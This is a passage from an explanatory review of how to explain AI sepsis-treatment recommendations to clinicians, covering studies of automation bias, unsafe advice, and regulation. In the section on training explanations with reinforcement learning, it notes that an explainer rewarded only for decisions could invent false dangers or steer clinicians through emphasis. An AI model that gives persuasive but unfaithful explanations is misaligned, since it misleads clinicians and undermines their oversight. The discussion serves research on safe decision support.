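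1. no recommendation
2. the recommendation in a sentence
3. the sentence and a chart of the five features that contributed most to the patient's assigned state
4. the sentence and a chart of five treatments, ranked by Q-value and coloured by how often clinicians had given them to similar patients

Clinicians rated the system's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with the sentence alone, and rated it 0.83 points more useful. But their decisions matched the recommendation about 42% of the time in all three formats, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each figure comes from only 24 decisions, so they differ by about two decisions. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could also have affected the ratings.

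The agreement rate hides a good deal of partial agreement. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians by how they used the advice:

| Behaviour | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Ignored the recommendation in every decision | 7 |
| Negotiated, by accepting some parts and rejecting or delaying others | 12 |
| Either followed the whole recommendation or decided alone | 3 |
| Accepted at least part of it every time | 2 |

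The negotiators took the advice on fluids or on vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. Each Q-value belongs to one cell of the grid, so an explainer would need to look up the cell that matches the clinician's plan. For example, if the policy recommends a vasopressor with little fluid, and the clinician starts the vasopressor but also gives a litre of fluid, the Q-value of the recommended cell doesn't apply. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* uses a measure that suits this behaviour. It records whether physicians chose a treatment that the AI mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or something else, and compares the rates with those of unaided clinicians.

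The clinicians' comments show how both charts misled them. The feature chart explained why the patient belonged to a particular cluster, but not why the policy preferred one treatment in that cluster. One clinician couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice. An attribution of the difference between the two treatments' Q-values would have addressed that question directly.

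One clinician looked at the ranked treatments and asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?", then decided to follow the ranking. However, the scores were the policy's estimates, not the recorded outcomes of patients who had received each treatment. Another clinician decided not to restart a vasopressor because the colours, which showed past practice, indicated that few others would have done so. Some colleagues worried that showing past practice would steer novices towards common mistakes.

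### Doses with and without an explanation

A larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of important features.

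| Information shown | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Doctors who saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, chose significantly different doses from doctors who saw no advice for the same patients. Adding the explanation didn't increase the effect. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that a simple list of features was unpersuasive. Some doctors said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. The doctors' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as a test of an explainer.

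This experiment measured influence but not whether the influence was good. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) therefore included deliberately unsafe advice. Thirty-eight physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and received four safe and two unsafe recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations, and the unsafe ones involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

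Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract reports that physicians rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where they didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. If those requests aren't counted as rejections, physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. Stopping a safe recommendation is a false alarm, and false alarms matter here as they do in a swap test.

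The screen showed four explanations at once: a verbal description of the difference between the Q-values, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and three influential training examples. In these experiments, the description of Q-values comes closest to the explainer's account of the margin. But every physician saw all four, so the study can't show whether any of them helped physicians reject unsafe advice.

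Eye tracking provides some indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of these physicians. The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 and 75 times, which did not clearly differ, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after an unsafe recommendation.

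The physicians rated the training examples the least useful of the four explanations, but they looked at that panel the most relative to its size on the screen. Looking at an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced a decision. Physicians may also notice an extreme dose without an explanation, so a dose that is only somewhat too high would be a harder test.

### When a language model gives wrong advice

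*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

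The training therefore didn't prevent harm from wrong advice. The trial had no group that received the same errors without supporting text, so it can't show whether the model's fluent writing increased the harm. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggested categories misled radiologists reading mammograms, even without any fluent argument. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

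Explanations often fail to stop clinicians from following bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants were given correct or deliberately poor recommendations with different forms of explanation. According to Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 summary of that study, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor recommendations.

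The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the model give that conclusion only partial support:

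| GPT-4's output | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw five options, but about as often as those who saw little explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. However, the format made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in every format, or both wrong in every format.

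Sources can be persuasive in the same way. When the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* saw a language model's answer with its sources, their accuracy on dermatology questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The danger appears in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong:

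| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The groups are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations, so the study doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, a treatment explainer carries a similar risk. A clinician who follows a working link to the patient's blood pressure may feel they have also checked the reason for A.

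Even a true statement about agreement may persuade people too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 online participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could also see separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time with or without agreement. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice.

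These participants were not clinicians, and agreement among a policy's networks may carry some information. But "all five networks prefer A" could sound like five independent opinions, even though the networks learned from the same records. Some evidence favors explanations that readers can verify. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that such explanations help readers check the original image when AI helps interpret chest X-rays. A radiologist can compare such an explanation with the image, but a clinician can't see the basis of a Q-value by examining the patient.

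### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers could train a language model directly to write explanations that lead to good decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. The explanations give hints about what to look for but no verdict.

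The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read a post and an explanation. They used these decisions to train a model of human readers. The model consists of five small networks that use a language model's internal representation of the post and explanation to predict how likely people are to choose each answer. Given two explanations of the same post, it correctly predicted which would lead to more accurate decisions 64.1% of the time, with ties counted as half correct.

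The second stage trains another language model to write explanations that score well with this simulated reader. The objective is to maximise

J = E[ log S(a = y | x, e) − β D − γ len(e) ]

x is the post, e the explanation, a the reader's answer and y the correct answer. S is the simulated reader's probability of answering correctly. D measures how far the trained model has moved from the original language model, and len(e) is the explanation's length. The constants β and γ set the penalties for D and len(e). The logarithm penalizes the worst explanations especially heavily. A fall in S from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the score by 0.69, compared with 0.12 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

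Shu and colleagues then tested the explanations on 1,277 people. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% with no explanation, 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model and 63.8% with explanations from the trained one. Accuracy was no higher than 55.2% when the model was trained on readers' stated preferences or on decisions simulated by a language model instead of human decisions. In a second task, identifying the party of a speaker in the US Congress, accuracy was 61.7% with the method and 50.7% with the speech alone.

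Applying this method to sepsis would require a correct answer y for every training case. Sepsis records don't contain one, though expert ratings of the treatments could stand in for it. If a developer used the policy's own recommendation as y, training would reward the explainer for persuading clinicians to accept every recommendation, including D in live use. The method also needs many human decisions. Its first stage used about 15 times as many as the 1,376 that 86 doctors made in Nagendran and colleagues' study.

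The objective contains no term for faithfulness, so a false reason gets the same reward as a true one if both lead to the same decision. Suppose experts prefer B in a case where the policy recommends A. An explainer could get a high reward by inventing a danger of A that was not a factor in the policy's recommendation. The clinician would make the right choice but learn something false about the policy, as with the bypass patient's radiology notes.

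Arguably, the decision matters more than a faithful account of the calculation, especially when that account would be too technical to use. Training for good decisions could even favour important facts, such as the near tie between A and B, over irrelevant detail. Shu and colleagues think that explanations that aren't fully faithful still play an important part in people's decisions.

The two aims can be partly combined. A developer could reward only explanations that pass the check against the tool record and include every required fact, and let training choose among them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a treatment policy. It would exclude invented dangers, but the explainer could still steer readers through emphasis. For example, one AI-written post from the study contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint could accurately describe the phrase as neatly balanced, which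 suggests AI writing, or as informal, which suggests human writing. The tests that change a tool result or the patient's features would therefore still be necessary after training.

### What the law expects clinicians to review

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. A policy that reads a stream of vital signs may therefore be excluded, however well its recommendations are explained.

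The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such software in January 2026. Under the FDA's approach to the review condition, clinicians need the reason for a recommendation and a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. They also need to know about relevant gaps in the patient's own data. The FDA has also considered urgent decisions to leave too little time for independent review, which is a particular problem for intensive care.

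The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is generally the case for software that recommends treatment. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act also creates a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which do not include drug dosing in intensive care.

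Whether a generated explanation could satisfy the American condition depends on what "the basis" means. A rationale like the one in R-LLMC serves the condition's purpose, because a clinician can use it to judge the dose without relying on the software. But the condition refers to the basis for the recommendation, which this rationale may not contain. An explanation that reports the inputs, the support filter, the margin and the networks' disagreement has a stronger case for meeting the condition, provided the developer also supplies the general information about the algorithm and its validation.

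A fluent explanation alone does not satisfy either law. The European duties cover the whole system, including its instructions and the means of overriding it. A display that allows review may still achieve little if physicians don't examine explanations more closely when the advice is unsafe.

### What to show first

The recommendation and its main qualification should appear together, before any longer explanation. For the running example, the display could begin with the near tie between A and B and how often clinicians gave each, then add:

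> The policy has no information from ultrasound or physical examination.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said their next step would include gathering more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. A display of the policy's recommendation should show the measurements and recent doses the policy received, because a clinician can check those against the patient and may find that one is missing or out of date.

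It is less clear whether clinicians should see the recommendation before they have a plan. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped more when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis. But Mishra and colleagues cite work showing that making people think more before they accept advice reduces over-reliance, though it takes more effort. Asking for the clinician's plan first also lets an explainer compare the recommendation with the treatment the clinician has in mind, but this extra step may take too long in an emergency.

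The interface should keep raw Q-values one click away and define the reward beside them. One clinician mistook the scores for patients' outcomes, so showing 0.62 without explanation on the first screen could mislead. The interface should also show doses with their real units and ranges. Sivaraman and colleagues' display showed one fluid level as 75 mL over four hours, an amount so small that a clinician compared it to sprinkling water on the patient.

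Displays should also present alternatives carefully. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, perhaps because the list seemed complete. A treatment display should therefore state that the grid leaves out other options, in addition to giving the required facts about the runner-up and the removed treatments. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means. Doing this with the networks' assessments would avoid drawing attention to agreement that may be uninformative. Clinicians would still need to know that the absence of a warning doesn't make the recommendation safe.

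Sometimes the display should state plainly that the policy has no good reason for its choice. The software can decide this from the record instead of leaving it to the language model's judgment:

| What the record shows | What the display could state |
|---|---|
| The margin is smaller than its spread across the networks | "The policy has no good reason to prefer A to B." |
| Very few similar patients received the treatment | "The records contain too few cases to support this estimate." |
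| The patient is far from every recorded state | "The policy has not learned from patients like this one." |
| Previous dosing accounts for most of the preference | "This recommendation mainly reflects earlier doses." |

A developer would have to set the limits for each message before deployment and test them with clinicians, since a warning on every patient would soon lose its effect. In live use, the second message should replace the usual explanation for D. An explainer that also gave a medical argument for D would supply a reason that has no basis in the policy.
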